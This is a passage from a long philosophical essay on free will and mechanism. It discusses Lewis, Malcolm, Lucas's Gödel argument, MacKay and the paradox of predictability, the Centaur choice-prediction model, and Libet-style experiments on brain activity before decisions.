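For the 1960 edition of *Miracles*, Lewis replaced the last ten of the chapter's sixteen paragraphs with twenty-five new ones. Smilde found that Lewis also removed the word "irrational" from the chapter. The new version, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism* (1960), distinguishes two senses of "because". "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster" gives a cause. "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up" gives a ground, since his staying in bed is evidence of the illness and did not cause it.

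Lewis now asked what grounds have to do with whether a belief occurs. If a chain of causes going back to the beginning of time produces the belief, he could not see how a lack of grounds would have prevented it. He answered that one thought can cause another when the thinker sees that the first is a ground for the second. He believed naturalism rules this out, because an act of knowing must depend solely on the thing known. He compared knowing to hearing. A ringing in the ears is not hearing if something other than an outside noise, such as a bad cold, fully explains it.

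The comparison helps the naturalist more than Lewis realised. A physiologist might explain every step by which the sound of a bell travels through the ear and the nerves to the brain, and the person would still hear the bell, because the bell started the process. The ringing caused by a cold is not hearing because no outside noise started it. But the comparison works less well for mathematics, since the number 108, unlike a bell, produces no vibrations. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen objects that principles of logic are abstract and so cannot influence anything. Taliaferro replies that a person's grasp of a principle can have effects even if the principle cannot. A mechanist can agree and add that grasping a principle is something the brain does, though Lewis thought this impossible.

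According to a reply to the revised argument on the secular website Internet Infidels (2020), a person's mental states depend on their brain, so removing their grasp of the grounds for a belief would mean changing the brain, and the changed brain might not reach the same conclusion. Goldman gave Malcolm the same answer about movements. The reply undermines the claim that the belief would have occurred anyway. Like Goldman's answer, it does not show that the person's grasp of the grounds, rather than some other feature of the brain, was the cause.

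The two sides also disagree about evolution. Lewis argued that natural selection could improve people's responses to their surroundings indefinitely without turning them into insights. People learn what light is from experiments and inferences about them, for example, not from having better eyes. The reply on Internet Infidels compares forming true beliefs with throwing a spear accurately, an ability that developed as brains grew larger and more complex. A gazelle may get longer legs from a random mutation, but it does not run faster by accident, because longer legs increase its speed. Similarly, a brain that is good at tracking the truth might have arisen through random mutations and still reach true beliefs reliably. This plausibly explains how an evolved brain could be reliable, but it explains less about how it could have insight.

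Lewis also answered that any such defence is itself an inference, when inference is the very thing in question. The Internet Infidels reply points out that someone could dismiss any theory this way, however good it was, and that Lewis had just agreed that people do reach truths by inference.

In the blog post *Distinguishing Two Theses in Anscombe*, Reppert (2021) separates two claims in Anscombe's paper. She argued that Lewis's 1947 argument failed as he had stated it, and Lewis agreed. She also claimed that nobody could refute naturalism by appealing to the validity of reasoning, but Lewis never accepted this stronger claim. According to Reppert, she did not repeat it when she later discussed his revised chapter. Smilde reports that in 1981 she thought Lewis had shown more recognition in the revision of how deep the problem was. But she complained that he had not explained how the thing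 known could determine an act of knowing, and she thought nobody had yet answered his question about how grounds are connected with the occurrence of a belief. Mechanists face this problem too, but the lack of an answer does not prove that brains cannot understand things.

### Malcolm's paradox of assertion

Malcolm tried to show in a different way that the mechanist is inconsistent. He had used the example of the man on the ladder to argue that mechanism leaves no room for intentions. If that is right, anyone who intentionally asserts mechanism provides a counterexample to it.

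Malcolm thought mechanism was logically consistent, since the universe might have contained only organisms whose every movement had a neural explanation. But he argued that mechanism cannot be true if someone asserts it. He compared asserting it to saying "I am unconscious", which nobody can say truthfully. A doctor can truthfully say that a patient is unconscious, but in Malcolm's view nobody can truthfully say that mechanism applies to everyone, because that includes the speaker. A mechanist could avoid this problem only by making an exception for themselves and treating other people as mechanisms.

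Malcolm added that a mechanist could not have rational grounds for the theory either. Something might cause mechanists to say that mechanism is true, but that cause could not be their reason for saying it. Some philosophers thought that mechanists could replace words like "deliberately" and "by mistake" with new ones. Malcolm replied that these philosophers underestimated the problem, because if nobody intended anything, no sounds would mean anything, and the new words would be as meaningless as the old ones.

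The paradox fails if the argument about the ladder fails. If an intention and a complete neural explanation can both be present, mechanists can assert their theory intentionally without inconsistency. The philosopher Paul Churchland later parodied arguments of this type. Someone who believes that a vital spirit keeps living things alive might argue that anyone who denies this must have no vital spirit, and must therefore be dead and unable to deny anything. The vitalist's argument fails because the critic has a different theory of what being alive involves, just as most mechanists have a different theory of what intending involves. Malcolm conceded that his paradoxes did not show mechanism to be false.

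### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas avoided these questions about causes and intentions by arguing from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions and rules so precise that a clerk could check any proof without understanding it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. The theorem implies that any consistent formal system that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers cannot prove every true statement about those numbers.

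Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about what the system can prove. He then constructed a statement, usually called G, that amounts to "This system cannot prove G". If the system did prove G, it could check the proof by calculation and so prove that G has a proof, which amounts to the negation of G. The system would then be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true because that is what it states.

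A second theorem follows from this one. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove that it is consistent.

### Lucas's argument against mechanism

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so whatever it can produce as true corresponds to what some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot produce as true.
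3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same holds for any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Giving the machine a random element does not help, because random choices between legitimate steps in a proof leave it within the same formal system, and random illegitimate steps would lead it into errors. Adding G to the machine's assumptions would create a new machine with its own unprovable statement. Lucas argued that even a machine with a built-in procedure for adding such statements one after another would be unable to prove a further one.

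The mathematician Alan Turing had already remarked that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has won only a "petty triumph", since nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas replied that a mind only had to find something each machine could not do, without outdoing them all together, just as every number has a larger one even though no number is larger than all the others. He described the dispute as a game in which the mechanist proposes a definite machine and Lucas looks for something it cannot do. He accepted that machines might far outdo people at most mathematics, and claimed only that each machine would miss at least one truth that a mind could see. The machine-checked proofs of long-open conjectures that AI systems produced in 2026 therefore do not refute his logical claim.

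Turing had also proved a theorem about the limits of computing machines, which is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies to machines more directly. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (2003), Lucas explained that he chose Gödel's theorem because it concerns truth as well as what a machine can do. G is true, although the system cannot prove it.

Lucas wrote that since Newton, people had felt forced to choose between a science that treats humans as automata and a morality that treats them as free. He thought that if no mechanical model of the mind could be complete, they would no longer have to choose. Scientists could study the brain without limit, but there would always be more to say about the mind. He admitted that other arguments against freedom remained.

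Even if Lucas's argument were sound, it would protect freedom less than it might seem to. By a machine, Lucas meant something that follows a fixed set of rules, like a computer program. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that the argument threatens the theory that the mind is a computer. But a physical process might follow strict laws even though no computer could calculate its results. The physicist Roger Penrose, who developed Lucas's argument, proposed that the brain relies on such processes. If he is right, the mind is not a computer, but a complete physical explanation of every choice might still exist. It is also hard to see why an ability to recognise certain truths of arithmetic would give people control over whether they accept a job or tell a lie.

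### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the most important objection in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. To go further than the machine, the mathematician has to know that the machine is consistent, which may be impossible to find out for a machine as complicated as a human brain. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction.

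Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including that 1 equals 2, whereas people reject most of what they could say. He acknowledged that people contradict themselves, but said they treat the contradictions as mistakes and correct them. He also considered a machine that hides its inconsistency, for instance by discarding the longer of two conflicting proofs, but thought it would be too arbitrary to count as a model of a reasoning mind.

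These replies make it reasonable to think that people are roughly consistent, but Lucas's argument requires the mathematician to know it. Lucas pointed out that Gödel had ruled out only a formal proof of consistency within the system, and he thought a mind could properly affirm its own consistency on informal grounds. He conceded that a mind that is a machine could not reach this conclusion, but said that nothing stops other minds from reaching it. This comes close to assuming what he wanted to prove. If people are machines, their informal arguments are also produced by a machine, and their confidence in their own consistency is not the kind of knowledge his argument requires.

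In later work, Lucas argued that a mechanist who offers a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency, since an inconsistent machine would be a hopeless model, and that the mathematician can then rely on this assurance. But the machine could prove G too if it were given the same assurance as a new assumption. Lucas would say that this makes it a different machine. The mathematician has also gained a premise, though, so the argument no longer clearly shows that a mind can see the truth of G unaided when a machine cannot.

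In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: A Reply to Mr Lucas* (1962), C. H. Whiteley said that Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He is known for an example along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Other people can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas has a different kind of mind from everyone else. Similarly, if a machine cannot consistently assert some truth about itself, the reason might be only that the statement refers to that machine.

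### A program nobody can identify

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that the mathematician cannot construct G without a description of the machine. Perhaps each person is a machine but cannot find out which one. Suppose neuroscientists give a mathematician a million pages of code and tell her that it describes her own mathematical reasoning. She could use Gödel's method to write down G for that code. To conclude that G is true and that the machine cannot prove it, she would also need to know that the code is consistent. If the code does describe everything she can prove, she cannot prove that it is consistent.

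On this view, Gödel's theorem shows at most that either people are not machines or they cannot know enough about their own programs to carry out Lucas's argument. Gödel himself was similarly cautious in 1951, when he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that the mind can never solve. A limit on what people can know about their own workings is much less surprising than a proof that the mind is not a machine. Such a limit also matters for predicting one's own choices.

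Lucas can reply that his game requires the mechanist to produce a definite machine, "one he can specify, and will stick to", and that someone who says only that people are machines of some unknown kind has not produced one. This is a reasonable rule for a game, but the truth of mechanism does not depend on whether anyone can win. A man can be sure there is a definite number of hairs on his head even if nobody could ever count them. In the same way, a program could describe a mathematician's reasoning even if neither she nor anyone else could identify it.

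## Predicting a choice and telling the person the prediction

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one moment, and could calculate without limit. If determinism is true, such an intellect could work out everything that will ever happen, including what each person will choose. Laplace wrote that "the future just like the past would be present before its eyes". This can seem more threatening than determinism alone, because it suggests that someone could know a person's decision while the person was still making it. But people react to predictions about themselves, so it matters whether the predictor tells them.

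### MacKay's brain forecast

Donald MacKay was a Scottish neuroscientist and Christian who thought that people could choose freely even if physics fully explained their brains. *A critical analysis of Donald M. MacKay’s contribution to theology and science* (Coghill, 2023) traces his argument to a puzzle he presented to a London discussion group in about 1952. MacKay had tried to imagine inspecting any part of his own brain. Some states of his visual system would change as soon as he looked at them. Similarly, if he believed a description of the part of his brain that records his beliefs, that part would change.

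MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, applied the puzzle to choices. Suppose a scientist records everything in a man's brain and calculates what he is about to choose. Reading a description of his own breathing might excite the man and change his breathing, but the scientist could allow for this in advance. MacKay thought nobody could do the same for the part of the brain that will take in the description. A description of the man's present brain leaves out his belief in the description, so it becomes outdated as soon as he believes it. If the description included this belief, it would be false until he believed it.

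MacKay concluded that logic does not require the man to accept the forecast before he decides. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) used "unconditional assent" to mean the assent that people who accept the theory and data behind a claim must logically give, "whether one likes it or not". Anyone who accepts an astronomer's premises can be logically required to accept the astronomer's forecast of an eclipse. The eclipse will happen whether or not they believe in it, but the brain forecast is reliable only while the man does not believe it. MacKay thought the man would be right to believe instead that he has a decision to make and that there will be no decision unless he makes it.

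A member of MacKay's audience suggested a way round the argument. Suppose a physiologist calculates that a man will choose prunes "out of cussedness" if he is told he will choose porridge. The physiologist writes down "prunes" and tells the man "porridge", and the written prediction turns out to be right. MacKay replied that the physiologist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he was told. If the man had seen the written prediction instead, it would have lost its validity.

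This reply works for a man who defies forecasts, but many people don't defy them. Someone who loves porridge and hates prunes may choose porridge whatever anyone tells him. A complete description of his brain would still become outdated when he believed it, but the much less detailed forecast "you will choose porridge" would come true whether or not he believed it, so he would be right to believe it. MacKay claimed only that choices would escape this kind of inevitability in significant cases, and he could say that a man with such a strong preference has little to decide. But people make many important choices for reasons just as strong.

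### Whether MacKay found only a limit on knowledge

Critics object that MacKay's argument shows only what the man cannot know. Suppose the scientist seals the forecast in an envelope, and the man opens it after breakfast and finds it was right. The forecast then seems to have been true all along. MacKay disagreed, because he thought a truth is something anyone would be right to believe.

That standard is too strict. If Anna's friends are planning a surprise party, it can be true that Anna has no idea there will be a party. She could not correctly believe this about herself, because believing it would mean knowing about the party. Her friends can still know that she has no idea, and her ignorance doesn't make it uncertain whether the party will happen.

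MacKay said the gap he had found in the man's case was a "logical gap in the structure of what he can validly believe", not a physical gap in the causes of his choice. This logical gap may explain why a person cannot look up their own decision instead of making it. It does not show that they could have decided differently, which is what concerns incompatibilists. Coghill, who is sympathetic to MacKay, finds a modal fallacy (a mistake in reasoning about possibility and necessity) in the argument, but believes a version using possible worlds can avoid it.

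### The paradox of predictability

The problem is easier to see in a device with no beliefs or brain. Jenann Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, the box flashes the other one. Philosophers call this a counterpredictive device. Laplace's intellect should be able to predict what the box will do, but if it has to enter its prediction, the prediction will always be wrong.

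Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, whose 2010 analysis Ismael recommends, put the problem into equations. Suppose a predictor has to forecast how a stubborn voter will vote in a referendum:

1. At time t1 the predictor writes down a prediction P, which is 0 for no or 1 for yes.
2. The voter sees P.
3. At a later time t2 the voter makes a choice A, also 0 or 1, and always does the opposite of the prediction, so A = not-P.
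4. The prediction is correct only if P = A.
5. So a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which is impossible.

If 1 stands for a yes vote and 0 for a no vote, the voter's rule is A = 1 − P, where P is the prediction the voter is told and A is the actual vote. A correct prediction requires P = A, so P = 1 − P, which gives P = 1/2. Since a vote can only be 0 or 1, no prediction told to this voter can be correct.

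The voter's behaviour may still be completely determined. Let U0 be the state of the universe at some time before the prediction. If determinism is true, U0 and the laws fix both the prediction, P, and the choice, A, so P = g(U0) and A = h(U0), where g and h stand for what the laws imply. An observer outside the universe can make a separate prediction, P*, that has no effect on anything inside it. For P* to be correct, the observer only needs to add the equation P* = A, and these three equations with three unknowns always have a solution. A predictor inside the universe has to add P = A instead, which gives three equations with only two unknowns, and these may have no solution.

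Suppose, for example, that the predictor writes 0 whenever it cannot find a correct answer. The outside observer can work out that it will write 0 and that the voter will then choose 1, and so can the predictor. But if the predictor wrote 1 instead, the voter would choose 0. So the predictor may know what the voter will choose and still be unable to give the voter a correct prediction.

More computing power would not help, since the box responds after it receives the prediction. The box doesn't need free will to do this. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) describes a version with two buttons and two bulbs, in which the green button lights the red bulb and the red button lights the green one. A short computer program can do the same by printing "false" when someone types "true", and vice versa. If such simple machines can falsify every prediction they receive, then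 a person's ability to do so is no evidence against determinism.

Announcing a prediction usually doesn't make it false. An astronomer's calculations have a negligible effect on Jupiter's orbit, and a machine that always did what people predicted would make every prediction correct. People fall somewhere between this machine and a voter who defies every forecast. A voter might ignore most forecasts but defy one from a campaign that was trying to manipulate her. Rummens and Cuypers call this "take-it-or-leave-it control" and argue that people could have it in a deterministic universe. This kind of control resembles ordinary agency more than automatic defiance does, because the voter responds to a reason for rejecting the forecast.

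### Working out a secret prediction

People can defy a prediction that nobody has announced if they can infer it. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven gave the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver infers from the refusal that the agent expects another accident, and he may then drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

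Scriven then considered someone who only suspects that a predictor is at work, and who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option they choose. If this person has all the predictor's information and enough time to analyse it, they can work out what it implies they will choose and then choose something else. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. He thought this was more serious than having to keep a prediction from the person it concerns: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He compared the result to Gödel's theorem, since more information would make some new predictions possible but leave others impossible.

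He thought statistical predictions would do no better. If the predictor expects a person to choose from the first half of a list r percent of the time, the person can do so 100 − r percent of the time instead. This method fails when r is 50, but the person could then pick almost any other percentage.

Scriven concluded that determinism is false if it means that someone could in principle infer every choice in advance. He preferred to define it as the claim that people could explain every choice afterwards. But in his proof, he confused what the information implies with what this predictor can correctly conclude from it. In a deterministic universe, complete information about the predictor and the chooser implies what the chooser will do. Scriven accepted that a third person could predict the choice if the chooser did not know what that person knew.

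It is also doubtful that both sides could finish their calculations. To predict the chooser, the predictor must work out what the chooser will conclude about the prediction, which depends on what the predictor itself will conclude. Ismael points out that this version leads to arguments about who can calculate faster, which her own version avoids by making the predictor reveal its answer.

### What a predictor inside the universe could know

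Ismael believes that Laplace's intellect could not exist inside the universe, even if determinism is true. To calculate the future, it would need to know the total state of the universe at some moment. No list of facts about particular objects would be enough, because something missing from the list might interfere. The intellect would also have to know that the list was complete, and Ismael argues that nothing inside the universe could know this.

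Relativity adds another obstacle to prediction, because no influence travels faster than light. A burst of radiation that leaves the Sun at 11:56 reaches the Earth just after 12:04. A predictor on Earth cannot know about the burst at noon, but it might disturb a device that is due to act at 12:05. Ismael infers that the events that could have affected a person by noon never completely fix what the person does at 12:05. Only a larger set of events does, including some that cannot affect the person until after noon.

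This is a good reason to deny that determinism guarantees a perfect predictor, but it is a weak defence of free will. Nobody controls bursts of radiation from the Sun, so a choice that depended on one would be no more up to the person than a choice that depended only on their past. Such influences also rarely affect what someone decides over lunch.

Ismael's account of decisions is more helpful. She imagines asking a machine what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be correct. She thinks that someone who wonders what they will decide can likewise answer the question by deciding, and they can't be wrong because the decision makes the answer true. Other people need evidence to predict the decision, but the person deciding can simply make it. This explains why the future feels open to someone who is deciding, and the explanation would hold equally well in a deterministic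 universe.

### Whether the paradox reveals something about the laws of nature

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), the philosopher Chris Dorst objected that ignorance cannot solve the paradox, because a predictor might guess the total state of the universe correctly. If it also knew the laws and made no mistakes, it should reach the right answer about the box, but the box would still make its prediction false.

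Dorst's solution depends on what laws of nature are. Many philosophers think that laws govern events. On the rival view, named after David Hume, laws only summarise everything that happens. Dorst compares a Humean law to a melody. A listener may recognise "My Heart Will Go On" after four notes, but the later notes help to make it that melody. Similarly, what the predictor says and how the box responds help to determine what the laws are. If the predictor was right about the state of the universe and calculated correctly, it must have been wrong about the laws, because the box's response has made different laws true.

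Dorst argues against the idea that laws govern events by imagining that God has written everything that will ever happen on a stone tablet. A person finds the tablet in their backyard, reads which light the box will flash, and predicts that light. Someone enters the prediction into the box, which flashes the other light. Since the tablet is accurate and the box is working, the reader must have mistaken "red" for "green", however carefully they checked. Dorst finds this mysterious if the tablet already exists, and thinks laws that already govern the future create the same mystery. On the Humean view, the tablet is not finished yet.

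If Dorst is right, the Humean view might help compatibilists too. Dorst notes that Helen Beebee and Alfred Mele had already used it against the argument that people's actions are not up to them because they control neither the past nor the laws of nature. If the laws summarise what happens, including what people do, it is less obvious that people have no influence over the laws.

But Dorst admits that the solution works only if facts about the future do not exist yet. That view seems to conflict with relativity and fits awkwardly with the usual Humean picture of laws. The mystery also may not need such a solution. The person with the tablet could read it correctly and say nothing, or read it correctly and lie. They just cannot read it correctly and report it honestly to a box that then does the opposite. Dorst concedes that this combination is logically impossible and may need no further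 explanation, but would prefer to have one.

Syrakos thinks the paradox disappears once people stop talking about predictions. He describes a row of dominoes with a heavy block near the end. In one slot the block holds up the last domino, and in the other it lets the domino fall. A demon has to predict what the last domino will do by choosing the block's slot. To predict that it will fall, he must put the block where it holds the domino up, and to predict that it will stand, he must put the block where it lets the domino fall. Physically, his task is to make a supported domino fall or an unsupported one stay standing. His failure is unsurprising and doesn't show that dominoes are mysterious.

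Syrakos would like libertarianism to be true, but he concludes that the paradox helps neither libertarians nor compatibilists. He is right that it does not reveal any freedom within determinism. He also describes a limit that applies even when nobody is trying to defy a prediction. Suppose a computer could predict its own complete state at twice the speed of real time. After 30 seconds it would contain a description of itself at 60 seconds. That later state would contain a description of its state at 120 seconds, and so on forever. A finite memory cannot hold this endless series of descriptions. The limit concerns complete predictions, so a person can still often predict that they will have coffee tomorrow without predicting the state of every neuron.

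The paradox is more useful against fatalism, the idea that people will meet the same fate whatever they do. Ismael reports that the philosopher Richard Holton used it against fatalists who think determinism gives people a reason to resign themselves to the future. Someone who hears that they will miss their daughter's wedding may respond by booking an earlier flight. Determinism implies that this response has causes too, but not that the person would have to watch helplessly while the forecast came true.

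### Centaur and the prediction of real choices

No actual predictor comes close to Laplace's intellect. Neuroscientists have predicted some simple choices from brain scans, but one of the most wide-ranging attempts to predict choices uses a language model called Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on more than 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, which included gambling games, memory tests and learning tasks. The researchers wrote out each session in words, with the instructions and results, and trained the model to predict the participant's responses.

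They then tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of the training, and measured the probability it gave to each choice those participants made. The geometric average of these probabilities was about 64 percent, compared with about 57 percent for psychologists' specialised models and 56 percent for Llama without the extra training. These figures are not the share of choices that each model guessed correctly. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

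The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur does not think like a person. In their tests it could recall 256 digits, while most people can recall about seven, and it could produce reaction times of a millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding questioned whether it understands the experiments. In some tasks it still predicted participants' answers well when Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to give one particular answer. This suggests it had learned patterns in the data that have little to do with what the participants were trying to do.

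Binz and colleagues had anticipated part of this concern by testing Centaur on modified experiments. It still predicted choices well when a story about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and when a gambling game had three options instead of two. These tests show that Centaur had not simply memorised its training data, but not that it follows instructions as people do. The criticisms weaken the claim that Centaur explains human thought more than they weaken the claim that it can predict choices in familiar kinds of experiment.

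Centaur predicts a person's choices from the situation and their earlier behaviour, much as another person might, without any information about their neurons. Its success is therefore not evidence for mechanism, which concerns physical explanations. The participants also never saw its predictions, and anyone who saw them and was paid to defy them could easily have made it fail. Its mistakes do not show that people are free either. They might come from missing information, weaknesses in the model or random activity in the brain, and random activity would not give anyone control over their choices.

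### Friends at a restaurant

A free choice can be easy to predict. List gives the example of friends at a restaurant who can predict what someone will order because they know that person's reasons. Suppose they know she is a vegetarian who hates mushrooms, and the menu offers steak, mushroom risotto and vegetable curry. They can be almost certain she will order the curry, but she still reads the menu and orders the dish she wants. If she sometimes ordered steak for no reason, she would be harder to predict but not much more free.

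A hypnotist might predict her order just as accurately because he has planted a command to say "curry" when the waiter arrives. His forecast threatens her freedom, since she would say "curry" even if she wanted the risotto. Her friends' forecast depends on what she wants, so if they learned that the curry contained chicken stock, they would expect her to order something else.

Incompatibilists can accept all of this. They can say that the friends' forecast is very reliable but not infallible, so she might still order the steak. In their view, her freedom is at risk if the past and the laws of nature allow her only one possible order, whether or not anyone at the table can guess it.

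## Libet's experiment and brain activity before a decision

Neuroscientists have looked for signs of upcoming decisions in brain activity, whereas Centaur relies on past behaviour. In 1983, Benjamin Libet reported that the brain begins preparing a movement about a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting to move. Many readers concluded that conscious intentions come too late to cause actions. Later experiments have weakened that conclusion, mainly by changing what scientists think the early brain activity is.

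### Flicking a wrist and watching a clock

Researchers had known since 1965 that a slow negative shift in voltage, called the readiness potential, appears on the scalp up to a second or more before people move at their own pace. It is hard to see in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Libet wanted to know whether people become aware of their intention to move as early as the readiness potential begins.

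Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, used data from five college students. A session went as follows:

1. The student watched a round screen on which a spot of light circled once every 2.56 seconds, like a very fast second hand.
2. After at least one full circle, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions the instructions were to let the urge appear on its own, without planning.
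3. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and electrodes on the forearm recorded the moment the muscle became active.
4. The student then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.
5. The researchers averaged the brain recordings from 40 movements and compared the start of the readiness potential with the average reported time.

In other series, students reported when they had actually moved, or when they had felt a weak pulse on the hand. The researchers knew when each pulse came, so they could measure how far off the reports were.

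| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, when the student had planned some of the movements | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series without planning | 535 ms |
| Student wants to move, according to the student | 204 ms |
| Student moves, according to the student | 86 ms |

Even when students had planned nothing, the readiness potential usually began about 350 milliseconds before they reported wanting to move. The students also judged the skin pulse to have come about 50 milliseconds earlier than it did. In a later essay, *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), Libet corrected the reported time of the wish by the same amount, moving it to 150 milliseconds before the movement and widening the gap to about 400 milliseconds.

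### Libet's inference and the veto

Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary movement unconsciously. In a later article, Haggard and Libet spelled out the reasoning. If the conscious intention comes after the readiness potential has begun, it "must be a consequence of brain activity, rather than the cause of it". To get from the timings to this conclusion, one has to assume that:

- the start of the readiness potential marks a decision to move, or at least the start of a process that leads to the movement;
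- people can report the time of their intention to within a fraction of a second;
- the urge they report is the conscious intention that would have caused the movement, if any did;
- an intention with an unconscious cause cannot itself cause anything;
- wrist flicks are a good guide to other choices.

A conscious state with unconscious causes can still affect what a person does. A person's body runs short of water before they feel thirsty, but the thirst can still lead them to get a drink. Likewise, an intention might result from earlier brain activity and then help produce the movement. The timings rule out only the idea that conscious intentions start the process from nothing.

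The students had also formed a conscious intention earlier, when they agreed to flick their wrists whenever they felt like it. Without that agreement, they would probably have sat still. Libet's measurements concern the urge that settled the exact moment of each flick, which is a small part of what the students intended.

Libet did not think he had refuted free will, because he proposed that people can consciously veto a movement after the brain has begun it. The wish to move came 150 milliseconds before the movement, and the command needed the last 50 milliseconds to reach the muscles, so he calculated that 100 milliseconds remained for a veto. Some students said they had felt an urge and suppressed it, but the equipment stored a recording only when a muscle moved, so it captured none of these cases. In a separate experiment, Libet asked people to prepare to move at a set time and then stop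 themselves, and a large readiness potential appeared before they stopped.

That experiment shows that a readiness potential does not make a movement inevitable. But if the brain prepares the urge unconsciously, it might prepare the veto the same way, so the veto may be no freer than the urge. Libet replied that a veto is a control function and may not need unconscious preparation, and that no experiment had shown that it does. His reply looks like an exception made to save free will. *There Is No Free Won't* (2013) later reported that brain activity just before a signal to decide predicted whether people would respond quickly or hold back.

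The window for a veto may also be too short. People who see or hear a signal to stop usually can't stop if it comes less than about 200 milliseconds before they would have moved, and Libet's corrected time for the urge falls within that period. But part of that time is spent noticing the signal, so someone who changes their own mind may need less.

### Brain scans and single neurons

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues tried to predict which of two movements people would choose and when they would move. Fourteen people each lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. They watched letters change on a screen and pressed a button with the left or right hand whenever they liked, then reported which letter had been showing when they decided. The researchers trained a program to tell left presses from right presses by the pattern of brain activity,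 then tested it on new presses.

According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a review of such experiments, the program was right 55 to 60 percent of the time up to seven seconds before people reported deciding, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The earliest information came from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and reached up to 57 percent accuracy.

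Seven seconds is far longer than Libet's third of a second, but the predictions are weak. In 2012, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could predict a person's next press about as well from their earlier presses alone. People are bad at being random, and someone who has pressed left three times in a row may feel it is time to press right. *The psychology of volition* (2013) points out that in tasks like this the experimenter is in effect asking people to be unpredictable, which takes some mental effort. The scanner may therefore have picked up traces of the last few presses rather than an unconscious decision about the next one. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) raised the same doubt about a later study by Soon's group, in which scans predicted with 60 percent accuracy whether people would add or subtract two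 numbers.

Even if the scans did pick up something about the next press, 60 percent accuracy suggests only a leaning. A diner who slightly prefers fish can still decide what to order when the waiter arrives. These results give little reason to think that conscious decisions have no effect.

Itzhak Fried and colleagues obtained stronger predictions in 2011 by recording single neurons. Their 12 participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The participants pressed a key whenever they wanted and used a clock like Libet's to report when they had felt the urge. The researchers recorded 1,019 neurons. Many of those in the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, gradually changed their firing rate over about 1.5 seconds before the reported urge. Using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, a part of this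 region that helps to prepare movements, a program could detect an upcoming urge 700 milliseconds in advance with more than 80 percent accuracy, where chance was again 50 percent. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* reports that when people chose which hand to use, neurons on the opposite side of the brain from that hand changed more.

This is good evidence that the reported urge has earlier causes in the brain, as nearly everyone who accepts mechanism would expect, but weaker evidence that the brain has already decided. The program learned to distinguish activity shortly before an urge from activity earlier in the same wait. To know whether the early changes determine the decision, researchers would also need to know how often those changes occur and then fade without any urge or movement. They cannot easily find this out if they select their recordings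 by working backwards from a movement.

### How averaging backwards creates a rising curve

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, argued that the readiness potential may not reflect a decision. People in Libet's task are told to move at some point, but not when. This instruction pushes them weakly towards moving, and their brain activity also fluctuates at random. In the paper's model, a movement happens when the push and the fluctuations together carry the activity over a threshold.

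In each short interval Δt, the activity *x* changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δt + noise

where *I* is the constant push and *k* is a leak that pulls the activity back down as it grows. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, ran the model with *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, the activity would stop rising when *I* = *kx*, which happens at 0.22. It would never reach the threshold, and the person would never move. The instruction keeps the activity fairly close to the threshold, and a chance fluctuation determines the moment of movement.

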